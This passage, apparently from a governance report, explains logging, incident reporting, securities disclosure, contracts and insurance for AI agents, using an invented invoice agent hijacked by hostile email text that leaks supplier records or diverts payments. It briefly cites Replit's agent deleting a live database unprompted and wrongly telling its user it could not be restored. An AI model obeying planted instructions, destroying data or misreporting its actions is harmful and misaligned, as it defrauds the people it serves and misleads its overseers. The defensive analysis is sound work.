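Time alone is also a reason to test again. CAISI's attack success rate rose from 11% to 81% although the model had not changed. For an agent that handles €6 million a month, a yearly adaptive test seems a reasonable minimum, with an extra test whenever someone publishes a successful attack on a similar agent.

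## Detecting an incident and reporting it to authorities

An owner who accepts the remaining risk also has to detect when it causes a loss. With an agent, detection depends mostly on what the surrounding software has already recorded.

### What to log

The model chooses each action from the user's prompt, the earlier steps and its memory. A useful log therefore keeps all three as they stood at that moment, together with the action itself. Rerunning the agent later is no substitute, because the model may act differently on the same text. For each act, an investigator needs these records:

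| Record | In the invented invoice agent | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| The text the agent read, and where it came from | The raw email, including hidden text, and any notes the software added from memory | Whether an outsider's instruction came before the act |
| The tool and its arguments | A draft payment, with the supplier number and the amount | What the agent tried to do |
| The identity used | The agent's own credential, and the person or system it was acting for | Whether the agent, a clerk or a thief made the call |
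| Any approval | The clerk's name, the time and what the screen showed | Whether somebody misled the clerk |
| The result | The payment software's answer and the bank's reference | Whether the act took effect |
| The versions in force | The model, system prompt and permissions | Whether a recent change opened the route |

The software that carries out the tool calls should write these records, and the agent's credentials should not allow it to change them. An agent's own account of events is poor evidence. Replit's agent, for example, wrongly told its user that he could not restore his database.

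Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can spot risks and substantial modifications and monitor the system in use. It lists specific fields only for certain remote biometric identification systems, so providers of other high-risk agents must work out which events to record. Nannini and colleagues name two draft standards meant to fill in the detail, prEN 18229-1 on logging, transparency and oversight, and prEN ISO/IEC 24970 on logging alone. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months.

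Those duties start in December 2027 at the earliest, and the hypothetical invoice agent is probably not high-risk. Its owner still needs the records, because the GDPR requires a controller to document every personal data breach, even one it doesn't have to report, and NIS2 requires a report on a serious incident to include the likely cause.

### Why an ordinary log misleads

An ordinary access log shows which account made a request and whether the account had permission. A hijacked agent uses its own account and has permission, so the log entry is accurate but doesn't show why the agent made the request.

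Patterns across many log entries can reveal problems that single entries don't. An ordinary invoice email calls for one supplier lookup. If a hostile email makes the invented agent look up all 1,200 suppliers, each lookup is permitted and each log line looks normal, but the number of lookups per email would jump from 1 to 1,200. The software can count lookups per email only if it stores the email's reference number with every tool call. The subsidiary could also add a decoy supplier that sends no invoices, so any lookup of that record should trigger an immediate alarm.

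Even a complete log may not prove what caused an incident. It can show that the agent read a hidden instruction and then followed it, which is strong evidence. But if the agent had read 40 emails in the same session, or had notes in memory from an earlier one, the investigator has more possible causes to rule out. Starting a fresh session for each email makes attacks harder and incidents easier to investigate.

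### What privacy law lets an organisation keep

A log that stores every email in full duplicates the mailbox, including the names, phone numbers and bank details of people who do not know the log exists. The GDPR allows an organisation to process personal data for security, but only as much as it needs and for no longer than it needs. The regulation does not specify how many days that is.

The time it takes to discover an attack is a sensible guide to how long to keep records. A supplier that waits 30 days for payment, and another 30 before complaining, would reveal a diverted payment after about two months, so the invented subsidiary could justify keeping the full text for 90 days. After that it could delete the text and keep the tool call, the identity, the approval, the result and a fingerprint of the email, a short code computed from its text. If the supplier still has the email, the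 fingerprint will show whether the agent read the same text. The owner of a high-risk agent would have to make such a scheme meet the six-month minimum.

The log also needs protection, because a thief who copies it gets everything the agent has read, and that theft may be a reportable breach in itself. The log should not contain API keys or passwords. Since it records which clerk approved what and how fast, it is also a form of employee monitoring, and in some EU countries the employer must consult employee representatives before introducing it.

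### First steps on suspicion

It is cheap to stop the invented invoice agent on a suspicion. It prepares about 15 payments per working day, and clerks can handle those by hand for a while. The subsidiary should settle in advance who may stop it at night, and then work in roughly this order:

1. Suspend the agent from outside. An instruction in the chat relies on the model to obey, and a full shutdown can erase working memory that investigators need. The same person should freeze any queued payments and, if money has left, telephone the bank at once.
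2. Revoke the agent's credentials, along with any others it could have reached. Then try the old ones to confirm that they fail. Cline deleted the wrong key, and an intruder used the one that still worked.
3. Copy the agent's memory, the suspicious email in its raw form, the tool results and the settings. The vendor and the company hosting the model may delete their own logs within weeks, so the subsidiary should ask both to preserve them.
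4. Trace what the agent did afterwards.

The last step, tracing what the hostile text may have affected, takes the longest. Once the agent has read the text, the investigator should suspect every later action that the model chose with that text in its session or memory. If the agent copied part of the text into a supplier's record, the investigator should also suspect any session that read the record. Nobody should restart the agent with its old memory until the tracing is finished, because any instruction planted in that memory would still be there.

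Investigators increasingly use AI assistants to search logs. Those logs also contain the hostile text, so the assistant should have no tools that could do harm and no way to send data out.

### Who reports, to whom and by when

Seven laws with reporting duties could matter to the owner of an agent, its vendor or the developer of its model:

| Law | Who reports | Trigger | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
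| Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), Article 14 | Manufacturers of products with digital elements | An actively exploited vulnerability, or a severe incident affecting the product's security | The national incident response team (CSIRT) and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | 24 hours; 72 hours; final report 14 days after a fix or mitigation (vulnerability) or one month after the 72-hour report (incident) |
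| NIS2, Article 23 | Essential and important entities | An incident that causes or could cause severe operational disruption or financial loss, or considerable damage to others | The national CSIRT or NIS2 authority | 24 hours; 72 hours; final report one month after the 72-hour report |
| DORA, Article 19 | Financial entities | A major technology-related incident | The financial supervisor | 4 hours after classifying it as major, and normally within 24 hours of awareness; 72 hours after that first report; final report a month later |
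| GDPR, Articles 33 and 34 | Controllers; processors must tell their controller | A personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | The data protection authority; also the people affected if the risk is high | 72 hours where feasible; people affected without undue delay |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | A serious incident, such as death, serious harm to property or a breach of fundamental-rights law | The market surveillance authority | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
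| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | A critical safety incident | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Large frontier developers | A critical safety incident | The state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |

These deadlines are outer limits. Most of the European laws also require the organisation to report "without undue delay", so an organisation that has the facts after three hours should not wait until hour 24. Deadlines set in hours include nights and weekends. If an operator discovers a significant incident on Friday at 16:00, its NIS2 early warning is due by Saturday at 16:00.

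The AI Act duty has little practical effect before December 2027. The two state laws cover frontier models and very large harms. California's definition of a critical safety incident includes a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. An agent that leaks supplier records because of a hostile email would not trigger either state's reporting duty, even if a frontier developer made the model.

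### When the clock starts

The reporting deadline can start running before an organisation fully understands an incident. In its draft guidance on the CRA, the European Commission treats a manufacturer as aware once it has made an initial assessment and has "a reasonable degree of certainty" that somebody is exploiting a vulnerability or that a severe incident has compromised the product. The Commission deliberately matched this test to those in NIS2 and the GDPR. It kept the test in the final guidance of July 2026, according to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act 24-Hour Reporting Duties Start September 11, 2026* (2026). The guidance isn't binding, but Jones Day expects market surveillance authorities to consult it.

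The manufacturer must begin the assessment immediately, no matter who reported the problem. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* lists a customer complaint, a distributor's notice and a media report as examples of how a manufacturer can learn of one. A manufacturer that left a customer's email unread for a week would therefore have a hard time defending a deadline counted from the day somebody opened it.

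Organisations with bad logs probably gain little from the test, even though they take longer to become reasonably certain that an incident has occurred. A regulator can ask why the assessment took so long, and poor logging may itself breach the duty to have appropriate security.

### One platform, but only for one law

Manufacturers file each CRA report once, through ENISA's Single Reporting Platform, which opened on 11 September 2026. The platform makes the report available to the manufacturer's national CSIRT and, except in rare cases, to ENISA. The CSIRT then passes it to its counterparts in other countries where the product is on sale. The platform doesn't accept NIS2 or GDPR reports.

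The EU has not adopted a single entry point for reporting under all these laws, though the Commission proposed one in November 2025. According to Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus and incident reporting*, it would cover NIS2, the GDPR, DORA, the CRA, the directive on the resilience of critical entities and the eIDAS rules on electronic identification. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* says that the NIS2 triggers and deadlines would stay the same, and only the place to file would change. Under the GDPR, controllers would have to notify the authority only of high-risk breaches and would have 96 hours to do so, according to Bird & Bird's *Digital Omnibus package*.

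The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) confirms that member states agreed their position on 21 October. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reports that they would replace the EU-level entry point with one in each country, plus an EU information point. Negotiations will begin only once the European Parliament has a position. Until a new law applies, an operator has to follow the current rules and file separately wherever its country has not already combined the forms. It should also check that any copy of NIS2 it consults is the law in force, because some law firms publish versions that include the proposed changes.

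According to ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, updated on 15 October, each person who files a report on the platform needs a personal EU Login account with multi-factor authentication. ENISA advises manufacturers to register on the platform only when they have something to report, but they can create the login accounts beforehand. The manufacturer must also choose the right CSIRT, normally the one in the country where it makes most of its product-security decisions. If it chooses the wrong one, the report may be invalid and the manufacturer has to file again.

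The 72-hour counter could also mislead manufacturers. The CRA counts 72 hours from awareness, but in October the counter showed a due time 48 hours after the manufacturer submitted its early warning. A manufacturer that filed its warning two hours after becoming aware would therefore see its next report marked overdue after 50 hours. Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre, in *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), also tells manufacturers to file within 48 hours of the early warning. ENISA says the counter doesn't change the CRA's deadline. It planned to correct the counter and released version 1.3 of the platform on 4 November, according to *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)*.

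When the platform is down, the manufacturer should file its report once the platform is back up. The manufacturer can warn its CSIRT directly in the meantime, but that warning doesn't replace the report.

### Does a hijacked agent count?

ENISA's answers do not mention AI or prompt injection, and no authority seems to have ruled on a hijacked agent since September, so vendors and operators have to apply the general definitions for now. Public information about such cases may remain scarce for some time, because ENISA's first trends report is not due until September 2028.

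Under the CRA, a vulnerability counts as "actively exploited" once reliable evidence shows that an attacker has used it against a system without the owner's permission. One past attack is enough. ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* refers to vulnerabilities that are "currently exploited", which is narrower than the legal definition. A vendor that relied on the factsheet might wrongly decide not to report an attack that had already ended.

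The CRA's definition of a vulnerability is broad enough to cover prompt injection, even if every language model is open to it. The definition includes any "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" of a product that a cyber threat can exploit. ENISA explains that a manufacturer must report active exploitation it learns of after 11 September 2026, even if it already knew about the vulnerability.

The reporting duty, like the CRA's ban on known exploitable vulnerabilities, makes more sense if it concerns a particular route into the product, for example "an email can make this agent change bank details without a check". Such a route can be used against a particular victim on a particular date, and it can be fixed. If prompt injection in general were the vulnerability, a vendor would report it only once, since ENISA requires only one notification for each vulnerability. The final report is due 14 days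 after a fix or mitigation, so it might never be required.

The customer's choices could still take a case outside the CRA. If the vendor shipped the agent with a check on bank details and the customer switched it off, the weakness is arguably in the customer's set-up. If the agent came without a check, the vendor should report the weakness.

"Severe incident" is harder to interpret because the CRA's recital and its articles describe it differently. Recital 68 describes an attack on the manufacturer's own development, production or maintenance, such as malicious code in the channel for security updates. The articles define the incident by its effect on the product's ability to protect data or functions, wherever the attack takes place. ENISA and the Irish centre use this wider wording. A recital can help to interpret an article but cannot override it, so a hostile email at a customer's site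 might count as a severe incident too. Reporting the email attack as an exploited vulnerability is safer, because it clearly fits that definition. The vendor has to choose one of the two categories on ENISA's platform, and the first two deadlines are the same for both.

A personal data breach is easier to recognise. The GDPR's definition covers the accidental or unlawful loss, alteration or disclosure of personal data through a breach of security. It doesn't require a malicious actor or a product flaw, and the data need not leave the organisation. If a hostile email makes the agent change the bank details recorded for a sole trader, the controller has suffered a breach by alteration. The same change to a large company's details may involve no personal data, and so no breach under the GDPR, even though the theft is identical.

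Applied to the kinds of case that have already occurred or that worry the invented subsidiary, the definitions give these results, assuming that the CRA covers the product:

| Event | Actively exploited vulnerability? | Severe incident under the CRA? | Personal data breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hostile email makes the agent change a sole trader's bank account | Probably | Yes on the articles' wording; doubtful on the recital's | Yes |
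| The agent reads the same email and the payment software blocks the change | Probably not, as no security breach results | Probably not | No |
| A forged invoice without hidden text leads to a payment | Only if the missing check counts as a flaw in the product | Doubtful | Usually not |
| A researcher shows the vendor an attack and harms nobody, as with EchoLeak | No, good-faith research is exempt | No | Not if the researcher uses only test data |
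| An intruder publishes a release with a stolen key, as at Cline | Only if the intruder also exploits a flaw in the product | Yes if the release contains malicious code; arguable if it doesn't | Only if it affects personal data |
| The agent deletes a live database unprompted, as at Replit | No, there is no malicious actor | Possible on the articles' wording | Yes, if the data are personal |

A vendor whose installable agent calls another company's model cannot leave the report to that company. The Irish centre tells manufacturers to report an exploited vulnerability in a third-party component once they confirm that it affects their own product.

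Whether an incident must be reported under NIS2 depends on the harm it could have caused as well as the harm it did cause. Suppose a hostile email diverts €18,000 through the invented agent. For cloud companies and some other digital businesses, the Commission has set a threshold of €500,000 in direct financial loss or 5% of annual turnover, whichever is lower. Electricity distributors follow national rules instead, but the threshold suggests that an €18,000 loss is small. However, Article 23 also covers incidents "capable of causing" serious harm. Before the redesign, the attacker who took €18,000 could have taken €6 million in a month. On a literal reading, that incident would be significant, while an €18,000 fraud against the redesigned agent probably would not. An operator can therefore use its worst-case figure to classify an incident, which is another reason to calculate it beforehand.

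### The invented leak, hour by hour

Suppose the invented subsidiary had bought its agent and had not yet redesigned it. The CRA covers the vendor's connector because it runs inside the subsidiary's network. A hostile email made the agent look up all 1,200 suppliers, and a flaw in the connector leaked the results through requests for remote images. On Monday at 09:00, the security team finds the records on an outside server. They include the names and bank details of 150 sole traders.

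| Time | Event | Subsidiary's clocks | Vendor's clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 09:00 | The team finds the records and recognises them as genuine | GDPR and NIS2 clocks start | None yet |
| Monday 09:20 | The team suspends the agent and revokes its credentials | Running | None yet |
| Monday 11:00 | The team finds the email in the log and calls the vendor | Running | The vendor must begin its assessment |
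| Tuesday 09:00 | | NIS2 early warning due, if the incident is significant | |
| Tuesday 15:00 | The vendor confirms that the attacker used a flaw in the connector | Running | CRA clock starts |
| Wednesday 15:00 | | Running | Early warning due |
| Thursday 09:00 | | GDPR notification due; NIS2 notification due | |
| Friday 15:00 | | | 72-hour notification due |
| Second Monday, 12:00 | The vendor releases a fix | | The 14 days for the final report begin |
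| Fourth Monday, 12:00 | | | Final report due |
| One month after the NIS2 notification | | NIS2 final report due | |

The subsidiary's GDPR reporting period starts at 09:00 because its own supplier records on a stranger's server leave little doubt that a breach occurred. It doesn't yet know how the records got there, but it can tell the authority what it knows and add the rest later. If the file had contained only a few names that might have come from somewhere else, the subsidiary could have investigated briefly before the period started.

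It is less clear whether NIS2 requires a report, because the leak doesn't interrupt the electricity supply. The case for reporting rests on the damage to suppliers and on what the attacker could have done with the agent's other tools. An early warning on Tuesday morning is still sensible because it is short, the operator can correct it later, and under NIS2 notifying does not in itself increase the operator's liability. The two authorities may compare the reports, so the subsidiary should make sure they are consistent.

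The subsidiary should also tell the sole traders quickly, although the GDPR requires it to notify the people affected only if the risk to them is high. A thief can do little with a bank account number alone, but can combine it with a list of open orders to produce a convincing fake invoice. The other 1,050 suppliers and the subsidiary's own clerks need the same warning, because a fraudulent email about a change of bank details may quote a real order number.

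The vendor must also inform its affected customers, and a CSIRT may do so if the vendor is slow. The Commission's draft guidance allows a manufacturer to give the details only to the customers concerned, which makes sense while other companies are still running the faulty connector. Those companies may first learn of the problem from the vendor's message, and their own reporting deadlines start to run once a quick check makes them reasonably certain that they have lost data too.

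If the agent had been a purely online service, the vendor's column would normally be empty. The vendor would still have to tell the subsidiary about the breach without undue delay, because it is a processor, and it might have its own NIS2 duties as a cloud provider. "Without undue delay" is too vague to plan around when the subsidiary has only 24 hours to make its first report, so the contract should set the vendor a fixed deadline, such as 12 hours.

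## Telling investors, customers and insurers

Most reports to cybersecurity authorities are not public, so investors, customers and insurers learn about an agent from securities filings, suppliers' publications, contracts and insurance applications. The hypothetical electricity subsidiary is not publicly traded, but its US parent is, and the parent's filings cover the whole group.

### What a reasonable investor would consider important

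The SEC's (2023) cybersecurity disclosure rules use the Supreme Court's general test of materiality. A fact is material if there is a "substantial likelihood" that reasonable shareholders would care about it when deciding whether to invest, or if it would have significantly altered the "total mix" of available information. The SEC says companies should resolve doubts about materiality in favour of investors.

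Most risks from agents are events that may never happen. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the US Supreme Court held that the materiality of such an event depends on its probability and magnitude, judged against the company's activity as a whole. The €6 million that a thief could have taken through the hypothetical invoice agent before its redesign would matter a great deal to a parent company that earns €20 million a year, and much less to one that earns €2 billion.

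The SEC declined to set a financial threshold for cyber incidents because an incident can be material without crossing one. Its examples of a material impact include harm to reputation, harm to customer or vendor relationships, and possible litigation.

In *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011), the Supreme Court held that reports of harm can be material to investors even when there are too few to be statistically significant. The company had received reports of users losing their sense of smell after taking its cold remedy, which brought in about 70% of its sales. By analogy, a vendor that earns most of its revenue from one agent could not ignore three successful attacks just because the tester had made only 300 attempts.

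### Where agent risk appears in the filings

A US listed company may have to discuss an agent in three places:

| Place | What the company must tell investors | When | What might concern the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk factors (Item 105 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's disclosure rulebook) | The material factors that make an investment risky | In the annual report, with material changes in quarterly reports | A hostile email could lead to false payments |
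| Cybersecurity section (Item 106) | How the company assesses and manages material cyber risks, whether those risks have materially affected it or are reasonably likely to, and how the board and management oversee them | In the annual report | Who reviews the agent's permissions, and how the group checks the model's vendor |
| Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | The material aspects of an incident's nature, scope and timing, and its material impact | Within four business days of deciding that the incident is material | A large diversion of payments |

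Risk factors have the longest history. Corporate Compliance Insights traces them to 1964 SEC guidance on "speculative" securities, which became a formal requirement in 1982. The current rule discourages companies from listing risks that could apply to any business, and requires those they do list to appear under a separate heading at the end.

Item 106 requires a company to disclose whether it has processes to oversee cyber risks from outside service providers, though it doesn't mention AI. If the group's agents run on a hosted model, those processes should cover the model's vendor. Foreign companies listed in the US must make similar disclosures in their annual report, Form 20-F.

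### When an attack on an agent requires a Form 8-K

The SEC defines a cybersecurity incident as an unauthorised occurrence that jeopardises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a company's information systems or the information in them. A hostile email that makes the invoice agent change a bank account fits this definition because nobody with authority asked for the edit, even though the agent has permission to edit the record. Accidental exposure of customer data can count too, so an agent that leaks records without an attacker could also cause a reportable incident.

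The definition covers systems that a company uses as well as those it owns. The SEC sees no reason for investors to care less about a serious breach because the data were on another company's servers. An attack on a hosted agent might require a filing from the vendor, the customer, both or neither, depending on how much it matters to each. The customer generally doesn't have to ask for information outside its regular channels with the vendor, so its filing may depend on what the contract requires the vendor to tell it.

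Jenner & Block's *SEC Adopts Rules on Cybersecurity Risk Management, Strategy, Governance and Incident Disclosure* explains that a series of related intrusions can require a filing even if each is immaterial on its own. If one fraudster diverted 20 invoices of €18,000 through the same weakness, the parent should therefore assess the combined loss of €360,000. The SEC dropped a proposal to make companies add up unrelated incidents.

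The four days start when the company decides that the incident is material, a decision it must make "without unreasonable delay" after discovering the incident. In the invented leak of 1,200 supplier records, the security team found the data on a Monday. If the parent decided on Thursday that the leak was material, the form would be due the following Wednesday. By then the subsidiary would have notified the European authorities and probably written to its suppliers, so the news might already be public. For a large group, though, a leak of this size would probably not be material.

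The SEC lets each company choose who makes the decision, but those people need the facts. In 2021 the SEC fined First American, a title insurer, about $490,000 because the executives responsible for its public statements had not been told that security staff had found a serious flaw months earlier. The hypothetical group needs a way to get such findings to the people in the US who write its filings, for example when a tester in Europe gets a false payment past the clerk.

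A company that lacks some of the required information by the deadline must say so in the form and add the information later. Filing late does not by itself count as securities fraud, and the company can still use a short registration form when it sells new shares. These protections do not cover a false or misleading filing.

### What changed in 2026

The SEC does not appear to have changed Item 105, Item 106 or Item 1.05 in 2026, although it is reviewing the whole rulebook. In January, its chairman, Atkins, complained in *SEC Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K* that the current rules produce a lot of immaterial information, and said he had ordered the review. On 10 April, five banking and securities associations asked the SEC to rescind or significantly narrow both cybersecurity items, 106 and 1.05, according to *Cybersecurity-Focused Regulation S-K Joint Trades Comment Letter* (Gharia,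 2026). SIFMA's *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026) asks for the same relief for foreign companies.

Ho (2026) reports in *SEC’s Atkins says no-action policy shift yields few proxy season disruptions* that Atkins has also spoken favourably of a "materiality overlay", which would let a company omit immaterial information even where an item of Regulation S-K requires it. This could shorten many Item 106 sections, because a company could leave out details of its processes that it judged unimportant to investors. The overlay would make little difference to Item 1.05, which already applies only to material incidents.

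The SEC planned to propose reforms in the autumn. Its *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026), proposed on 13 November, would change the rules on executive pay but would not amend Items 105 or 106 of Regulation S-K. The parent should therefore prepare its next annual report under the existing rules and check for further proposals before it files.

### What companies write

Most large companies now include AI in their risk factors. The Conference Board, a business research group, found in October 2025 that 72% of S&P 500 companies disclosed at least one material AI risk, up from 12% in 2023. Reputational harm was the most common concern, and about a fifth of the companies mentioned cybersecurity. These figures show how many companies mention AI risks, but not whether their warnings are precise or copied from a competitor.

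Bloomberg Government's *Companies Weigh AI Cyber Risks in Disclosures to Atkins’ SEC* (2026) reports that HP told investors it expected more sophisticated attacks because of AI, and that Broadcom warned of AI-powered attacks that use deepfakes. Both warnings are about criminals who use AI. An investor who read only warnings like these would not learn about the different risk a company faces when its own agent reads strangers' email.

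Eric Juergens, a lawyer at Debevoise & Plimpton, told Bloomberg Government that it would be easy to draft a risk factor that applied to 95% of companies but gave investors very little information. He recommends describing the company's own systems, which also makes questions from SEC staff less likely. Companies can also overstate their safeguards. The parent would misdescribe its main safeguard if it claimed that a person checks every payment when clerks approve most of them unread.

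### Why "could" can mislead

A risk factor usually says that something bad "could" happen. If it has already happened, a reader may wrongly conclude that it hasn't. In 2018 Google found a software flaw that had exposed user data on its social network, Google+. Its parent, Alphabet, then told investors in quarterly reports that its risk factors had not materially changed. A federal appeals court ruled in 2021 that shareholders could sue, because warning about a risk that has already come true can mislead.

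The same court took a similar view in 2023 of Facebook's warnings about misuse of user data. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal but dismissed it in 2024 without deciding the question. Some other courts are more forgiving because they reason that readers understand risk factors as warnings about the future, not reports on the present.

The SEC has brought such cases as well. In October 2024 the technology company Unisys agreed to pay $4 million after describing its cyber risks as hypothetical, although it knew of two intrusions in which attackers had taken gigabytes of data. Two of the five commissioners dissented. The agency has since become more cautious, and in November 2025 it dropped its case against the software company SolarWinds. The lawyers who spoke to Bloomberg Government expect less aggressive enforcement, but still expect the SEC to act if a company does not disclose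 a material incident at all. Shareholders can also sue, whether or not the SEC acts.

A warning that prompt injection "could" cause losses is fair if the payment software blocked a hostile instruction and no money moved, but misleading if several subsidiaries have already lost money this way. A company may not know which is true, because a successful injection can look like ordinary supplier fraud. Before using the word "could", the parent company should check whether an agent had read the emails involved in any of the year's payment losses.

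### Two versions of the same risk

Suppose the invented parent has introduced the redesigned invoice agent in all its subsidiaries, where the agents prepare $400 million of payments a month. At that size the risk might well matter to shareholders. A vague risk factor could read:

> We use artificial intelligence in our operations. These technologies are new, and errors, misuse or cyberattacks could harm our business, reputation and results.

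A more informative one could read:

> Our subsidiaries use AI agents to read supplier emails and prepare about $400 million of payments a month. Hostile text in an email can make an agent act against our instructions, and no available method fully prevents this. The agents cannot change bank details or release payments; our employees do both. In March 2026, a supplier used this weakness to obtain about $60,000 for work it had not done, and an employee approved the payments. Failures in employee review or in our payment software could cause larger losses.

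Every sentence in the first version would be true of almost any large company. The reader learns that the parent uses AI, but not what for, how much money is involved or whether anything has gone wrong.

An investor can tell from the second version that the main danger is false payments and that the group relies on its employees and payment software to prevent them. The $60,000 loss is tiny for such a group, but it shows that an attack has already got past both the model and a clerk. Omitting it would make the final "could" misleading. The investor still can't tell how likely a large loss is, but the parent probably doesn't know either, and inventing a percentage would be worse than leaving it out.

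### Does candour help attackers?

When the SEC proposed its rules, companies objected that disclosing an ongoing incident would warn the intruder, and that news of a weakness could attract other attackers. They were especially worried about weaknesses in services that many companies use. This worry applies strongly to agents, because a flaw in one popular connector may affect every customer that has installed it.

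The SEC accepted part of the argument. It dropped a proposed requirement to disclose whether a company had fixed the problem, and it does not require technical details that would impede the response. It refused to let companies wait until they had contained an incident before disclosing it, because investors would trade at the wrong price and insiders could profit from what they knew. The rule allows a delay in two situations. Telecoms companies that must hold back news of a data breach under federal communications rules can file up to seven business days after notifying the authorities. Any company can delay if the US Attorney General finds that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. That delay can last up to 120 days in extraordinary cases, and longer only with the SEC's permission.

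Petitioners told the SEC in 2025 that the provisions for delaying disclosure were too complex and narrow. According to DLA Piper's *The future of the SEC's cybersecurity disclosure rules* (2025), they also argued that public disclosure conflicts with confidential reporting meant to protect critical infrastructure. In November 2023, a ransomware gang tried to exploit the rule by complaining to the SEC that one of its victims, the software company MeridianLink, had not disclosed the attack. Companies did not have to file these incident reports until the following month, but the complaint showed how a disclosure duty can give extortionists another threat.

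These are good reasons to keep an unrepaired flaw out of a public filing, but they do not justify vagueness about the general risk. Attackers already know that agents can follow hostile text, and a fraudster can guess that a large company uses software to read invoices, so the informative statement above would help them very little. They would gain much more from learning that clerks approve payments under $5,000 without opening the invoice, or which connector is still unrepaired. The parent can describe what the agent does, what kind of limit it has and what losses have occurred, while keeping thresholds, product versions and the wording of successful attacks private.

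### What suppliers tell their customers

Customers need more technical detail than investors do because they have to decide what access to give the agent. Several large model developers publish attack success rates, but many sellers of agents publish much less. The *2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey published in February 2026 by researchers at MIT, Cambridge and other universities, examined 30 prominent agents. It found no published results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of them, and no information about third-party testing for 23.

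An earlier edition covered 67 agents and found outside safety evaluations for fewer than 10% of them. The later edition found them for 7 out of 30, but the researchers chose the agents differently, so the higher share doesn't establish an improvement. A developer may also test an agent and keep the results private. A buyer can ask for those results under a confidentiality agreement and treat a refusal as a warning sign.

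Security advisories are more useful once a product is in use. A good advisory lists the affected versions and explains what an attacker could do, whether anyone has exploited the flaw, and whether customers need to act. A CVE identifier lets customers match the advisory to their own list of software. But advisories and CVE identifiers were designed for individual flaws that a vendor can fix, such as a connector that leaks data through image links. A model's general tendency to follow hostile text has no single fix, so a vendor with no open advisories may still sell an agent that is easy to hijack.

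From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to publish information about vulnerabilities they have fixed, including their severity and effects. In justified cases, manufacturers may delay publication until users have had a chance to install the update. This rule is a sensible compromise between candour and secrecy. It will not usually cover agents sold purely as online services.

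Investors can also read what vendors tell customers. In the SEC's case against SolarWinds, a judge dismissed most of the claims but allowed a fraud claim over a security statement on the company's website. The statement described strong passwords and access controls that the company allegedly lacked. The SEC later dropped the case. An agent vendor that promises customers "complete protection from prompt injection" could face a similar fraud claim from its shareholders.

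### Who pays under the contract

Nannini and colleagues point out that an agent's provider and the provider of its underlying model may be separate legal entities with separate duties. The customer often has a contract only with the agent's provider, and has to hope that this provider accepted responsibility for problems caused by the model.

Software contracts often limit the vendor's liability to the fees the customer paid over the previous year. If the invented subsidiary had bought its agent for €60,000 a year on those terms, it could recover at most 1% of a €6 million loss. Many contracts also exclude indirect losses and treat anything done with the customer's credentials as the customer's own act. A hijacked agent uses those credentials, so such a clause could leave the customer with the whole loss.

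The subsidiary should therefore ask for a clause that treats an action caused by hostile content as unauthorised, and for a higher limit on claims about security failures. A vendor might reasonably refuse to cover losses that occur after the customer switches off a safeguard or gives the agent extra tools, so the contract should list the settings the vendor considers safe. It should also require the vendor to provide logs, because without them neither side can show whose part of the system failed.

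### What insurance covers

Some insurers have started to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. W. R. Berkley, a US insurer, drafted a much broader "absolute" exclusion for policies that cover directors and professional mistakes. It excludes claims arising from any actual or alleged use of AI. The invented parent might have no cover under a directors' policy with that exclusion if shareholders sued over a misleading statement about its agents.

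The Verisk exclusions matter less for the stolen invoice payment, because general liability insurance mainly covers injury and damage to other people. A company whose own money is stolen would normally claim under a crime or cyber policy. American courts have disagreed for years about whether these policies cover a payment an employee makes because of a fraudulent email.

A fraudster posing as a supplier persuaded the oil company Apache to change the supplier's bank details. An Apache employee phoned to verify the request, but used the number on the fraudster's letter. A federal appeals court held in 2016 that Apache's computer fraud insurance did not cover the loss, because the email was only incidental to the payments. Two years later, another appeals court held that American Tooling Center, a manufacturer that had sent about $834,000 to a fake supplier, was covered.

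Computer fraud insurance could cover losses caused by a hijacked agent more readily than those caused by a deceived employee, because the attacker's text acts directly on software and no person decides to pay. An insurer could reply that the company had authorised the agent to make payments. If a clerk approved the agent's draft payment, as in the redesigned system, the case would look more like the older cases of deceived employees. Many insurers now sell separate cover for "social engineering" fraud, often with a low limit and on condition that the company verifies changes of bank details by telephone. The subsidiary should ask its insurer to confirm in writing that a false payment prepared by an agent is covered.

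A few insurers offer policies designed for AI. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, began selling cover backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London for losses when an AI product performs worse than expected. This cover requires a record of the product's initial performance. It suits a model that gradually becomes less accurate, but an attack can succeed against a model whose normal performance hasn't changed. AIUC, a US start-up launched the same year, checks agents against its own security and safety standard, AIUC-1, and links the result to insurance. This is closer to what the owner of an invoice agent needs, although AIUC has mixed incentives because it both writes the standard and profits from selling the insurance.

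An applicant for insurance should be able to show the insurer the agent's permissions, recent test results, the approval process and records of past losses. The information it provides must also be accurate. In 2022, the insurer Travelers asked a court to cancel International Control Services' cyber policy, alleging that the company had overstated its use of multi-factor authentication. The company agreed to the cancellation. If the hypothetical subsidiary declares that a clerk telephones every supplier whose bank details change, but the clerk skips the call on busy days, the subsidiary may have no insurance cover for a theft.
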